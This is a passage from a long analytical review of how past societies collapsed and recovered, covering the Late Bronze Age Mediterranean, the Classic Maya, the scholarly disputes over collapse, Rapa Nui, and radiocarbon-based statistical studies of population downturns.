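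The results depend heavily on the political rule. The network hardly ever failed when the researchers required one political link, and it collapsed before they had removed anything when they required three. They chose two because it was the only number that gave an interesting result, and no historical evidence shows that a Bronze Age state needed two allies to survive. The commercial rule matters less, because thresholds of a third, a half and two thirds gave similar results. The researchers had wanted a more realistic rule, under which a state falls if it loses its only source of some essential good, but too little is known about who traded what.

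The two-ally rule also determines how the modelled collapse ends. The smallest group that can satisfy it is three states that are all allied with one another. Once Egypt falls, only Assyria and Babylonia remain, and neither can have two allies, so both must fall however much they trade. In reality all three survived. Linkov and colleagues find some support for their model in the fact that these three are the last to fall in it. But they reject the scenario that starts with the loss of Egypt and the Hittites because Egypt never totally collapsed. By that standard their preferred scenario fails too, because Egypt eventually falls in it.

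The links come mainly from one book, Cline's *1177 BC: The Year Civilization Collapsed*, so a different historian might have drawn a different network. Dropping the weaker links makes the network more fragile, since a weakly connected ally might still have sent grain or soldiers. Ugarit, a single city among nine regions, is in the model partly because so many of its tablets survive. A port whose archive was lost would look less important, even if it handled as much trade.

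The published account is also inconsistent in two places. It lists mainland Greece both as a node whose loss does no damage and as one of the two whose loss brings down another. This changes little, since the damage is at most one node. It also describes the three severe pairs as destabilising "more than five of eight" nodes, but losing Egypt and Ugarit leaves three standing, so the count for that pair is five.

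The model's more plausible finding is that no single loss did much harm. This fits the system's history of surviving many earlier disasters and the result that dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones. The collapse may have spread from the Hittites and Ugarit to everyone else, but that is one of several possible sequences. Linkov and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which the states fell is unclear, so no one can check whether each fall helped to cause the next.

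### What vanished, what shrank and what adapted

Nobody rebuilt Ugarit. The Hittite Empire disappeared from central Anatolia, along with its administration and its use of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Mesopotamia. In northern Syria and south-eastern Anatolia, smaller "Neo-Hittite" kingdoms kept some Hittite traditions, including carved stone reliefs and a hieroglyphic script. The kings of Carchemish, the most important of these kingdoms, could claim descent from the Hittite royal family, but each kingdom controlled only a small part of the old territory.

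Greece lost more and took longer to recover. People kept living at some of the old centres, such as Tiryns, but they built no new palaces, and the office of the *wanax*, the supreme ruler, disappeared. Some places, such as Lefkandi on the island of Euboea, kept up contact with the east, so Galaitsi and colleagues' description of a country of isolated village economies is a little too bleak. About four centuries passed before exchange across the region again resembled what it had been.

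Writing disappeared from Greece as well. Mycenaean scribes had used Linear B, a script with nearly ninety signs for syllables and many more for goods, almost entirely for palace accounts. The skill was very easy to lose because only a few specialists had it and they all worked for the palaces. When the palaces fell, nobody had a reason to train another scribe. Greece then went without writing for roughly four centuries, until Greeks adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who lived in coastal cities in what is now Lebanon. That alphabet had only 22 letters, so a merchant could learn it without years of schooling. Nobody could read the old Linear B tablets until Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952.

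The Phoenician cities, including Byblos, Sidon and Tyre, came through the crisis largely intact and took over much of the trade that Ugarit had handled. Their ships later reached North Africa and Spain. Further south, most of the small Canaanite kingdoms vanished, and new ones such as Israel and Judah eventually replaced them.

Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia survived. Egypt kept its kings, scribes and temples, but lost its territories in Canaan and spent long periods divided between rival rulers. Assyria held out at first, then went through a century or more of drought, famine and attacks by neighbours, including the Aramaeans of Syria. It expanded again in the ninth century BCE and became the strongest power in the Near East.

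Cyprus is the hardest to classify. In the model it falls in the first round, and some climate researchers likewise hold that drought and raiders brought the island's towns down together. Knapp and Manning reject the evidence for this. The Cypriot sediment core behind the claim has only three radiocarbon dates and is very imprecisely dated for the centuries after 1300 BCE. The researchers who studied the core also thought that the harbour town of Hala Sultan Tekke was already in decline by the fourteenth century, but excavations there show no loss of prosperity until people left. Any break in writing was shorter than the one in Greece, since Iron Age Cypriots used a script that probably descends from their Bronze Age one. Archaeologists still disagree about how far the island's later kingdoms continued earlier ones.

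### Features that went with recovery

Resilience researchers often list five features that should help a state: diverse resources, links to others, modularity, redundancy and the capacity to adapt. Several survivors seem to fit the list. The Hittite Empire was modular because Carchemish had its own court and could govern without Hattusa. Egypt had diverse resources. The Nile flood did not depend on local rain, and regions that escaped the worst of the drought could help cover losses elsewhere. Egyptian officials in Canaan adapted to the dry conditions by breeding hardier cattle and growing more grain. Linkov and colleagues, drawing on Cline's *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), credit Assyria and Babylonia with resilience and adaptation. They also see the alphabet and the spread of iron as part of a reorganisation that the collapse made possible, an idea close to the adaptive cycle.

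Old trade links were less clearly useful. They had helped states through earlier shortages, but several states recovered without relying on them. Assyria used conquest to get supplies it had once traded for. The Phoenicians recovered through trade, but they had to build much of their network anew.

All these explanations came after the outcome was known, and each survivor has a different one. Testing them means checking whether the societies that vanished lacked the same features, and some of those societies had them. Greece had several separate palace kingdoms, so by the same reasoning it was modular, yet its palaces all fell. Canaan was also divided into small kingdoms, and those on the northern coast thrived while most in the south disappeared. Modularity may have helped societies survive, but it clearly wasn't enough on its own.

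Distance may explain part of the pattern. Assyria and Babylonia lay far from the coasts that raiders attacked, and the drought that Manning and colleagues found was in central Anatolia. A state that lost less at the start had more left to rebuild with, an advantage that reflects resistance to the shock rather than recovery from it. Climate may also have slowed everyone's recovery. According to *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a review of research on climate and war, the region stayed cooler and drier through the twelfth and eleventh centuries BCE. Greek villages in 1100 BCE were rebuilding without palaces or writing, and perhaps with poorer harvests than their ancestors had.

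One state's recovery could also be a disaster for another. Assyria's new empire took tribute from the Phoenician cities and the Neo-Hittite kingdoms, and in 717 BCE it annexed Carchemish, which had outlived the Hittite Empire by more than four and a half centuries.

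## Archaeological case: the Classic Maya lowlands

The Maya lost their cities in the southern lowlands but went on building cities in the north. Outcomes therefore differed within a single people, whereas in the eastern Mediterranean some peoples kept their states while their neighbours lost theirs.

The lowlands cover the Yucatán Peninsula and the land at its base, now parts of Mexico, Guatemala and Belize. In the Classic period, roughly 200 to 900 CE, they contained dozens of city-states. Each had a *k'uhul ajaw* or "holy lord", a hereditary king who held religious, military and political power. The cities traded, formed alliances and fought, but none ever ruled all the others. Archaeologists who mapped the ruins with airborne lasers put the peak population at as many as 16 million, according to Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*.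 Other estimates are far lower.

### What ended and what continued

Demarest (2013), in *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén*, dates the collapse to between 750 and 1050 CE, when nearly every lowland city-state emptied or shrank drastically. The holy lords disappeared, along with the temples, carved monuments and hieroglyphic texts that had supported their rule. Rulers had stopped putting up dated monuments by 998. The southern interior lost the most people. Much of it was almost empty by 900, according to Dunning, Beach and Luzzadder-Beach (2012), in *Kax and kol*.

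Dunning and colleagues estimate that people took at least 125 years to leave the southern cities, so the region as a whole does not meet Cumming and Peterson's criterion that a collapse should typically take less than 25 years. Individual cities could fall much faster. At Dos Pilas, in the south-west, the besieged inhabitants tore down parts of their own temples and palaces to build walls, but attackers destroyed the city in 761.

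Much else in Maya society continued. Chichén Itzá, in the north, flourished in the tenth century, and Mayapan became a large northern capital after 1200. Joshua Rapp Learn (2024) reports in *Why the idea that the Maya civilization 'collapsed' is wrong* that these capitals rose and fell while the rural population around them hardly changed for centuries. People lived continuously at Lamanai, in Belize, from about 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Farmers also kept working some wetland fields through the collapse. The last independent Maya city did not fall to the Spanish until 1697, and over 6 million Maya people are alive today, according to Popular Science.

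### Droughts recorded in a stalagmite

Since the 1990s, climate researchers have linked the collapse to drought, at first mainly using mud from lake beds. As in the eastern Mediterranean, the dates were too imprecise to match a particular drought with the last monument at a particular city. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a stalagmite from Grutas Tzabnah, a shallow cave less than 100 km from both Chichén Itzá and Uxmal, the leading city of the Puuc hills.

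Water dripping from the cave roof added a layer of calcite about a millimetre thick to the stalagmite each year. Rain in a dry year contains more of the heavy isotope oxygen-18, and the calcite preserves the difference. The team took about a dozen samples from each layer, 2,449 in all, enough to tell the wet season from the dry season within a single year. The maize harvest depends on the summer rains, and a yearly average can hide their failure. A year of measuring rain and drip water at the cave confirmed that the seasonal signal reaches the stalagmite.

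The researchers counted the layers like tree rings and tied the count to the calendar with 15 uranium-thorium dates. Their main record covers 871 to 1021 CE. The whole record could be off by up to six years, but the lengths of the droughts are nearly exact.

The study defined an extreme drought as three or more wet seasons in a row, each more than one standard deviation drier than average. Maize, beans and squash all fail in such droughts. The stalagmite shows eight of them in 150 years, and the longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942. The longest drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten years. If about one wet season in six were this dry and they fell at random, a run of three or more would occur only about once in 300 years, so the dry years must have come in clusters.

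James and colleagues then compared the droughts with radiocarbon dates and monument dates from the two nearby centres:

| Years (CE) | Rain at the cave | Uxmal and the Puuc hills | Chichén Itzá |
|---|---|---|---|
| 893–916 | Three droughts of several years each | Uxmal's inscriptions run from 895 to 907, and the region's last dated monument is from 910 | The older part of the city declines |
| 929–942 | One drought of 13 years | Uxmal's political system ends around 950 | A newer part recovers and grows |
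| 942–1021 | Three droughts more than ten years apart, with wet spells between | A few places keep some inhabitants | The city flourishes, and its last dated monument is from 998 |
| After 1021 | The stalagmite stops growing, and one in Belize records severe drought | The last inhabitants leave | The city declines between about 1025 and 1050 |

Uxmal was more exposed to drought than Chichén Itzá. The Puuc hills around it had excellent soil but almost no natural water, so people depended on reservoirs and cisterns. Chichén Itzá stood on lower ground, took tribute from much of northern Yucatán, and may have traded maize for more durable goods from central Mexico. A city that can collect food as tribute from places with better harvests can survive a local drought. But Chichén Itzá also had favorable weather after 942, so its recovery doesn't clearly show that tribute or trade helped.

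The droughts match the political changes less closely than the table suggests. Archaeologists still disagree about Chichén Itzá's dates, and a ruler who stopped carving monuments may have kept ruling a populated city. Daniel James told Eos, a science magazine, that the overlap in timing does not mean that drought caused these changes or was even the most important factor. Sophie Warken, a climate researcher at Heidelberg University who did not take part in the study, wants a longer record to check whether these droughts were exceptional for the region.

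The record also starts too late to explain the collapse in the south. Dos Pilas fell more than a century before 871, and people left Tikal, one of the greatest southern cities, in the middle of the ninth century.

### A decline without a local drought

Itzan was a southern city in what is now Guatemala, beside a small lake. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, studied a core of mud from the lake that records 3,300 years of human activity. They compared four kinds of chemical trace:

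- **Coprostanol**, a compound from human faeces, as a rough measure of how many people lived nearby.
- **Soot compounds**, for how much people burned.
- **Carbon in leaf wax**, which differs between maize and most forest plants.
- **Hydrogen in leaf wax**, which depends on rainfall and on how fast the soil dried out.

The traces of people, fire and maize all peaked around 850 CE and fell sharply by about 950. The hydrogen isotopes showed no sign of drought. They varied by only 22 parts per thousand over the whole record, compared with 55 at Lake Salpetén, 95 km to the north-east. The team suspects that the mountains to the south kept the weather steady, because moist air from the Caribbean drops its rain as it rises over them.

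Since Itzan's population fell without a local drought, Gwinneth and colleagues suggest that the cause lay elsewhere. Drought may have weakened other cities, and the effects could then have reached Itzan through war, refugees, fallen dynasties and broken trade, much as failures spread in the Bronze Age network model. The researchers offer this only as a possibility. Their sediment core records the decline but not these links, and it would look the same if people had left because of a purely local quarrel.

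The core is also too coarse to rule out short droughts. The team took one sample for every 50 to 100 years, and the dates are uncertain by about a century, so a 13-year drought could easily be missed. The core is evidence against a dry period lasting many decades, which records from some other lakes in the lowlands show.

Evidence for the links comes from excavations along the same river system, the Pasión, which carried jade, feathers and obsidian between the highlands and the lowland cities. Demarest, who has long excavated there, reports that farmers were leaving their villages or moving to defensible sites by about 730. After Dos Pilas fell, the port of Cancuén grew rich, partly because competing routes had closed and perhaps because lords and craftsmen fled there. In about 800, attackers destroyed Cancuén too and killed its king, queen and more than thirty nobles. Another besieged town,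 Aguateca, burned at about the same time.

This supports the idea that trouble spread from city to city, but not that drought elsewhere triggered it. The villages emptied before the earliest severe drought, which some climate records put at around 760, and Demarest dates the region's wars to a century before most of the droughts. He attributes the wars to rivalry among a growing number of noble families, who competed for thrones and for the imported luxuries that displayed their rank. His account is close to Turchin's theory of competition among elites.

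### Why people did not go back

The Maya had recovered from an earlier crisis. In the second century CE, they left El Mirador, a southern city with some of the largest pyramids in the Americas, and many other centres. By the sixth century, most of the regions that had declined were flourishing again. Most of the south had no such recovery after the ninth century. Dunning and colleagues report that the forest returned within 100 to 200 years, but that people returned to only a few areas.

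Water is their main explanation. Much of the southern interior has a dry season of more than four months and few lakes or rivers. Tikal had neither, and its groundwater lay about 200 m down, according to *Molecular genetic and geochemical assays reveal severe contamination of drinking water reservoirs*. Its builders sloped the paved plazas so that rain ran into reservoirs. After people left, any large group resettling the city had to repair or replace these works before it could survive a dry season. Reservoirs may also have made the original fall worse. *Conceptualizing socio‐hydrological drought processes* simulated a Maya society with and without them. The society with reservoirs grew larger, then declined more steeply during drought.

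The lakes of central Petén, in northern Guatemala, fit this explanation, because they hold water all year and people stayed there. The Pasión valley does not fit, because it is among the best-watered parts of the lowlands and still had few people for centuries. Some people did stay there. Johnston, Breckenridge and Hansen (2001), in *Paleoecological Evidence of an Early Postclassic Occupation in the Southwestern Maya Lowlands*, found evidence of refugees living around one of the valley's lakes.

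**Soils** explain less. Farmers had cleared much of the forest, which eroded the slopes and made the soil less fertile. Diamond's *Collapse* made this a famous part of the story, though some archaeologists reject that account. Worn-out fields could have kept people away for several generations, but soils recover under forest, and the south stayed thinly settled for far longer. Demarest argues more narrowly that southern soils suited small, varied, carefully tended plots but not the production of large surpluses for export.

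Trade mattered more in the centuries after the collapse because its routes changed. Turner and Sabloff (2012), in *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands*, argue that merchants who had carried goods overland across the peninsula began to ship them around it by sea. Coastal towns could also sell salt, cotton and cacao. The Pasión valley had nothing comparable to export, which may explain why it stayed sparsely populated despite its water. But the shift was probably an effect of the collapse as well as a cause, since merchants had fewer customers inland once the cities there had emptied.

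**Loss of faith in rulers** is the hardest explanation to test. Holy lords claimed to bring their people prosperity, so failed rains and lost wars discredited them and perhaps the gods as well. Dunning and colleagues suggest that people came to see the abandoned lands as unlucky. In Yukatek, a Maya language still spoken in the north, *kol* means an ordered field and *kax* means forest or land returning to forest, which the Maya regard as dangerous and full of spirits. But such beliefs did not always keep people away. Maya settlers returned to the southern town of San Bartolo about 550 years after its abandonment and reconsecrated the old buildings.

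Some people may have preferred life outside the cities. UC Santa Barbara's *Why Classic Maya cities rose and fell* describes a model that combines data on population, war, farming and climate. In it, people gathered in cities when drought and conflict made crowding worthwhile, and left when the land nearby wore out and better rains made the countryside more liveable. Douglas Kennett, one of the researchers, said he was most surprised that people left as the climate improved. That conflicts with the view that drought drove them out, and deciding between the two depends on how accurately researchers can date the departure. If Kennett is right, many farmers became freer when the cities ended, and their descendants had little reason to rebuild them.

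### Recovery by moving elsewhere

These explanations all compare the south with other places. Resettling a southern city meant clearing forest and digging out reservoirs, while the north and the coasts already had wells, harbours and markets. Demarest argues that the south faced no such competition after the second-century crisis. By the ninth century, states elsewhere in Mexico and Central America had built economies around long-distance trade in everyday goods, and the Maya towns that prospered afterwards joined that trade.

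Whether the Maya recovered depends on the area measured. On the scale of Riris and colleagues, the southern interior alone would score close to 0 for recovery. The whole peninsula would score higher because northern and coastal towns made up for part of the loss, but the north never held as many people as the south had at its peak. Archaeologists cannot tell how many southerners moved away and how many died early or had fewer children.

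The old form of government recovered least. Later Maya cities still had rulers, nobles and great inequality, but lineage heads, merchants and warriors shared more of the power. Nobody rebuilt the system of holy lords, and the Maya who survived kept their farming and much of their culture without that system.

People could recover by moving only because they had somewhere to go and could get there. Dunning and colleagues cite evidence from ancient and colonial times that losses were probably worse when rulers stopped people from leaving or when the surrounding land was already full. In the Belize River valley, the distance could be short. Farmers on the hills moved out as the climate became more erratic in the ninth to eleventh centuries, while households on the river's soils appear to have thrived, according to *Classic Maya landscape adaptation, agricultural productivity, and political dynamics*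 (2025).

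## Disputes over whether societies collapse at all

In 1988 the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote that ancient states and civilisations do not collapse, if collapse means the complete end of a political system and of the civilisation around it. The Maya seem to support his view, since their holy lords disappeared but millions of Maya are alive today. Other critics have argued that writers on collapse blame the wrong causes or choose their cases badly, or that ordinary people often gained when a state fell. The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

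### Governments that ended and peoples who did not

*Questioning Collapse* (2009), a book of essays by fifteen scholars, took up Eisenstadt's view. Its main target was Jared Diamond, whose bestseller *Collapse* argued that several past societies ruined themselves by damaging their environment. *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience* (2010), by McAnany and Yoffee, who edited the essays, accepts that crises can be painful and even catastrophic. But it argues that a social order and its people very rarely end together, because governments may fall quickly while family structures and beliefs change slowly. McAnany and Yoffee call this resilience, meaning that a system absorbs a disturbance and keeps its basic structure and functions.

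McAnany and Yoffee are right about the people, but they set a very high standard for collapse. If both the social order and the population have to end, hardly any event in history qualifies. Tainter's definition requires only a rapid loss of political complexity, and by that standard collapses are common. Middleton (2012) argues in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a review of the debate, that states collapse but civilisations usually do not. He criticises McAnany and Yoffee for seeming to suggest that collapse almost never happens, which readers could take to mean that environmental damage is no concern. He also points out that when a population survives but its culture changes profoundly, scholars may see either collapse or resilience, depending on which of the two they are studying.

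Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, argues against Eisenstadt that some societies did collapse, even by Eisenstadt's own definition. The Hittite and Mycenaean political systems ended completely, along with most of the way of life around them, although the Greeks kept the names of some of their gods. Cline adds that scholars who speak only of "transformation" risk hiding how much people suffered.

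Diamond reviewed *Questioning Collapse* in *Nature* in February 2010 without telling readers that the book criticized his work. He saw no sense in praising a society's resilience if most of its population vanished or everyone ended up dead. McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010) replied in *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse* that not everyone had died in the cases they had studied, and that Diamond was confusing social change with extinction.

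The Norse settlements in Greenland are a good test of this exchange because Greenland really did lose its whole Norse population. Diamond argued that the settlers damaged their pastures, failed to learn from the Inuit, and came to a violent end. Middleton reports that the colony lasted almost 500 years, that its western part emptied near the end of the fourteenth century and its eastern part about a century later, and that nobody has found evidence of a violent end. He thinks it more likely that people gradually sailed back to other Norse lands as the climate cooled. Diamond also said that the Norse had starved. When one of his critics asked Niels Lynnerup, who had studied the Norse skeletons, Lynnerup said he had no idea what evidence Diamond could mean. Although Diamond was probably wrong about how the colony ended, it did end and the Norse never rebuilt it.

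### Explanations that outrun the evidence

Middleton's larger objection is to the causes given for collapses. In the 1990s, the archaeologist Harvey Weiss and his colleagues attributed the fall of the Akkadian empire in Mesopotamia, around 2200 BCE, to a drought that emptied the farmland in the north. Later excavations showed that people stayed in most of the major northern cities, and that cities declined at different times. A member of Weiss's team revised the date of the event she had identified in the soil. The empire had also forced together cities that were normally independent, so its breakup is easier to explain than its creation.

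Researchers have also disagreed about dates in South America. Some blamed a long drought for the end of Tiwanaku, a state centred near Lake Titicaca in the Andes. Others replied that water around the lake did not run short until the end of the eleventh century, after attackers had destroyed one of Tiwanaku's main colonies.

Middleton wrote before Manning and colleagues published the Gordion tree-ring record and James and colleagues published the Yucatán stalagmite record. These records largely provide the better dates he asked for, at least in central Anatolia and northern Yucatán, but not the evidence he also wanted of how people responded and why the response failed.

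Butzer (2012), in *Collapse, environment, and society*, tried to supply that kind of account for Egypt's Old Kingdom, the state that built the great pyramids. He traces its fall through several steps:

1. For more than a century, kings exempted the estates of temples and powerful courtiers from tax, while the treasury went on paying for their funeral cults.
2. The Akkadians destroyed Byblos, the port through which Egypt imported timber, wine and oil. This cut off a source of royal income, and the trade stopped for about 250 years.
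3. King Pepi II reigned for so long, about 94 years by the usual dates, that his death around 2184 BCE left the succession in doubt. About twenty powerless kings followed within roughly two decades.
4. The Nile floods may have failed around the same time and caused a famine.
5. Provincial strongmen fought one another until a southern dynasty reunited the country after about 2040 BCE.

The evidence for the failed floods comes mainly from Lake Turkana, in East Africa, whose main river rises in highlands with a climate like that of the Blue Nile's source. The lake's water changed at roughly the right time, but the dates are approximate, and Butzer calls the link possible but unproven. He concludes that collapse is "multicausal and rarely abrupt". He also rejects the suggestion in Diamond's subtitle that failure is something societies choose. He finds it implausible that anyone would opt for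 extinction, as he said in the University of Texas at Austin's *It's Not the End of the World…*

An account with this many causes is more believable than one that blames a single drought, but it is also harder to refute. If new evidence showed that the Nile had flooded normally, Butzer could drop the fourth step and keep the rest. His account doesn't show which of the steps Egypt could have survived.

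### Societies that met the same shock and lasted

Someone who studies only societies that collapsed can easily mistake a common hardship for the main cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe drought hits 100 societies and spares another 100. Ten of the first group collapse, and eight of the second. A historian who looks only at the 18 collapsed societies finds that ten of them, or 56%, had a drought, and concludes that drought is the main cause of collapse. But 90 of the 100 societies hit by drought survived, and drought raised the chance of collapse only from 8% to 10%.

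Diamond compared societies that collapsed with societies that did not, according to a review of *Collapse* in American Scientist. In his own account of the book, which appears in RealKM's *Collapse*, he names Japan and New Guinea as places with no documented collapse in more than 10,000 years. But he knew how each case had ended when he chose it, so his comparisons cannot show how often a society with damaged land or a worsening climate survives.

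Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* that the study of climate in history suffers from many biases and often overlooks how the effects of a change in climate vary from place to place. They examined societies that lived through two cold periods, in the sixth century and from the thirteenth to the nineteenth. They found five ways populations survived and often prospered: taking up new economic opportunities, relying on robust sources of energy, drawing on trade, reforming institutions, and migrating. Degroot told Grist that it would be rare for a whole society to collapse because of climate change.

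Their own cases have the opposite bias. According to the Max Planck Society's *Learning from past climate changes*, the researchers assembled case studies of societies that had adapted. Such cases show that people can survive a harsh change in climate, but not that they usually do. Measuring how often they survive requires a sample chosen without regard to the outcome, which the builders of large historical databases are trying to assemble.

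### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) lies in the Pacific, 3,700 km west of South America. Polynesian settlers reached it by about 1250 CE and carved hundreds of giant stone statues called *moai*. In the account that Diamond made famous, they cut down the palm forest to move the statues and clear land for a population of perhaps 15,000. Without trees, the soil eroded, the islanders could no longer build good fishing canoes, and in the 1600s they fell into famine, war and cannibalism. European visitors in the eighteenth century estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there. If both figures were right, the population had fallen by 80–90%.

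The figure of 15,000 is the weak point in this account. Nobody counted the islanders before the first Europeans arrived in 1722, and Middleton cites estimates of the peak population that range from 6,000 to 30,000. Several archaeologists regard these estimates as largely guesswork. The visitors would have seen the same thing if the island had never held more than about 3,000 people.

Researchers can use DNA to test for a population crash without a headcount. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Most of them probably lived after the supposed crash, and all were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population is small, some combinations of genetic variants become common by chance. Reproduction breaks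 these combinations into shorter pieces with each generation, so their length indicates how long ago the population was small.

The results showed that the population hit a low point about 800 years before these people were born, which fits the arrival of a small founding group, and then grew steadily. The researchers also simulated island histories with a second fall in the 1600s and compared the simulated DNA with the real DNA. Histories in which only 10–50% of the population survived did not match, and the best match had no second fall.

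This is strong evidence against the disaster Diamond described, but the test cannot show how many people lived on the island or whether they went hungry, and it might not detect a population loss of a fifth or a third. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues stress that their findings concern population and not the environment. The island did lose its forest, though scholars disagree about how much of the loss was due to the settlers and how much to the rats they brought, which stopped the palms from growing back.

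Separate evidence supports this. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) used radiocarbon dates from the island to test four explanations for how its population changed. None of the fitted models included a collapse before European contact. There were too few dates to show which explanation was best, so this study alone would not settle the matter.

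Written records document a later catastrophe. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Only a few came home, and a smallpox outbreak then reduced the population to about 110. Middleton cites one historian's estimate that 94% of the islanders died or left between 1862 and 1871. The statues also fell later than Diamond's account implies. Visitors in 1722 and 1770 reported none on the ground, James Cook saw fallen ones in 1774, and by the 1860s none were standing.

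Rapa Nui therefore did suffer a collapse, but about two centuries later than in the popular account, and outsiders caused it. The islanders seem to have adapted to losing their forest over several centuries, but they had no defence against armed raiders and a new disease that arrived within a few years of each other. Their descendants still live on the island and are working to bring their ancestors' remains home.

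### Whether commoners gained

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that historians confuse the well-being of a royal court with that of its subjects. Early states taxed grain, forced people to work, took slaves, and crowded people together where disease spread easily. When such a state broke up, many of its subjects could scatter and keep more of what they grew. Kemp argues something similar in *Goliath's Curse*, as part of his theory that inequality makes states fragile.

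Written sources can't settle whether a society collapsed, because the people who could write usually had the most to lose. Around 2120 BCE, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi had an account of civil war and famine in Egypt carved in his tomb. It describes starving people wandering in search of food. Other Egyptian texts lament that the poor and the rich had changed places. The poor may have welcomed that reversal, but they would hardly have welcomed the war and famine.

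Archaeology provides more evidence of what commoners thought. Middleton describes how ordinary people in the Río Verde valley in southern Mexico rejected some of the elite's goods and customs after their state fell, and put its sacred places to new uses. In a former colony of Tiwanaku, potters dropped the images associated with the elite, and people systematically destroyed the temples. These finds suggest that many subjects resented their rulers, but they do not show that people ate better or lived longer afterwards.

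Skeletons can help answer that question, because adults tend to be shorter if they were hungry or often ill as children. Kemp points out that people became taller and healthier after the collapses at the start and the end of the Bronze Age's great empires. In the Roman world, people were shorter when the population was large and grew taller as it shrank.

This does not prove that the state had kept them short. W. M. Jongman and two co-authors, who compiled the Roman measurements, found that other signs of diet improved under the empire even as people became shorter. They attribute the loss of height to diseases that spread through dense cities and along trade routes. The historian who writes the blog ACOUP suspects that burial customs also distort the figures. Wealthy Romans were often cremated, which leaves no skeletons to measure, so the surviving bones may come disproportionately from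 the poor. Jongman and his co-authors considered and rejected this explanation.

Population changes also complicate the evidence from height. If famine or plague kills a third of the farmers, the others have more land each, and their children may grow taller under any government. The best test would be a region where the state fell but the population stayed the same. We can also learn little from bones about the people who died during the upheaval, and later generations could be taller even if the one that lived through it suffered terribly.

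The evidence supports the claim that some commoners gained from some collapses, which is weaker than Scott's or Kemp's boldest statements. Rome fits their view poorly. Kemp accepts that much of the population suffered when the western empire fell, because whole provinces had specialised in a few products and relied on trade for the rest. By the same reasoning, he warns that a collapse today would be much worse than most ancient ones. A Maya farmer whose king had fallen still knew how to grow maize, but most people now cannot farm or forage for themselves, and modern states have far deadlier weapons to use as they fall.

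### How to read the cases

The critics have shown that "did this society collapse?" is usually too vague to answer. Greenland lost all its Norse inhabitants, although many may have lived out their lives elsewhere. Greece lost its palaces and its writing, although the names of some of its gods survived. Rapa Nui lost a far larger share of its population than Europe did in the Black Death, but its people and some of their traditions survived. A single verdict of collapse or resilience would hide these differences, so each outcome needs its own measure of recovery.

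A state's survival also doesn't show that its people fared well. Egypt came through the crisis after 1200 BCE with its monarchy intact, but Butzer's figures show that grain prices in the following decades rose to eight times their usual level, and at times to 24 times. In 1156 BCE, the craftsmen who built the royal tombs went on strike because the government had not paid or fed them.

The cause and date of a case also need checking before anyone draws a lesson from it. For decades, writers used Rapa Nui to show that a society can destroy itself, but the best evidence now points to raiders and disease. The critics' claim that people nearly always outlast their governments is much better supported, though most of the people in their examples could grow their own food.

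## Statistical comparisons of many past crises

To rely less on cases chosen for their outcome, several research teams have collected hundreds of crises, scored each by the same rules, and looked for features associated with better outcomes. Different teams have measured how many people were active in a region, what went wrong during a crisis, and how many years a state lasted.

### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

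Because most prehistoric peoples left no census, Riris and colleagues estimated changes in population from charcoal, bones and seeds, which laboratories can date by how much carbon-14 remains in them. They assumed that more people leave more datable remains. Each date is a range of possible years, so they spread its probability over that range and added up the probabilities for a whole region. A well-funded excavation can produce dozens of dates from one village, so to avoid inflating the total, they pooled dates from the same site that lay within 50 years of each other.

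For each region, they then fitted a curve of steady growth and generated 1,000 artificial sets of dates from it to find the range of totals to expect if growth had been steady. A downturn is a period when the real total falls below that range. They applied this method to 16 regions that other archaeologists had already studied, from the Arctic to the tropics.

The median downturn lasted 98 years. Of the 154 downturns, 47 lasted 50 years or less and 29 lasted more than 500. One in the Near East took 2,070 years to reach its lowest point. The researchers left out downturns shorter than about ten years because these are more likely to be statistical accidents. The data therefore describe long declines, some of which may have begun with a shock, and would not include a plague from which a population recovered within eight years.

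The scores for resistance and recovery are easier to interpret in a simpler form. Let d be the share of the starting population lost by the lowest point, and r the share of that loss regained by the end. If the population does not end above its starting level, the two formulas become:

Resistance = (1 − d) / (1 + d)

Recovery = r / (2 − r)

In the earlier example of a population that fell from 100 to 60 and recovered to 90, d is 40% and r is 75%. The median recovery score in the data was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78% of the loss.

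Riris and colleagues mainly found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in recovery, and no other feature improved the predictions enough to stay in the final models. Downturns with climatic, cultural and mixed causes did not differ detectably in resistance or recovery, although 65 of the 154 had no clear cause. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people who lived partly or wholly from wild food. The researchers speculate that survivors of downturns learn more about their land, build stronger ties with neighbouring groups, and pass on what worked.

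### Weaknesses in the finding about frequency

Part of this result may come from how the team measured frequency. For each downturn, they used:

Frequency = 1,000 × (number of downturns in the region so far) / (length of this downturn in years)

The frequency measure divides by the length of the downturn, so a shorter downturn gets a higher frequency. Short downturns also tend to be shallow, because the population has less time to shrink. Suppose two populations are each in their region's third downturn, and each loses 0.1% of its starting size every year until halfway through. One downturn lasts 100 years and the other 1,000. The first population shrinks by 5%, which gives a resistance of 0.90 and a frequency of 30. The second shrinks by 50%, which gives a resistance of 0.33 and a frequency of 3. Frequency and resistance rise together here even though neither population learned anything.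 A fairer measure would count the downturns in a fixed period, for example the preceding thousand years, regardless of how long the current one lasts.

The method for detecting downturns could have a similar effect. When a region has more dates, the expected range is narrower, so a smaller dip counts as a downturn. Well-dated regions may therefore show more downturns and shallower ones. The statistical models include a separate average for each region, which should remove some but not all of this problem.

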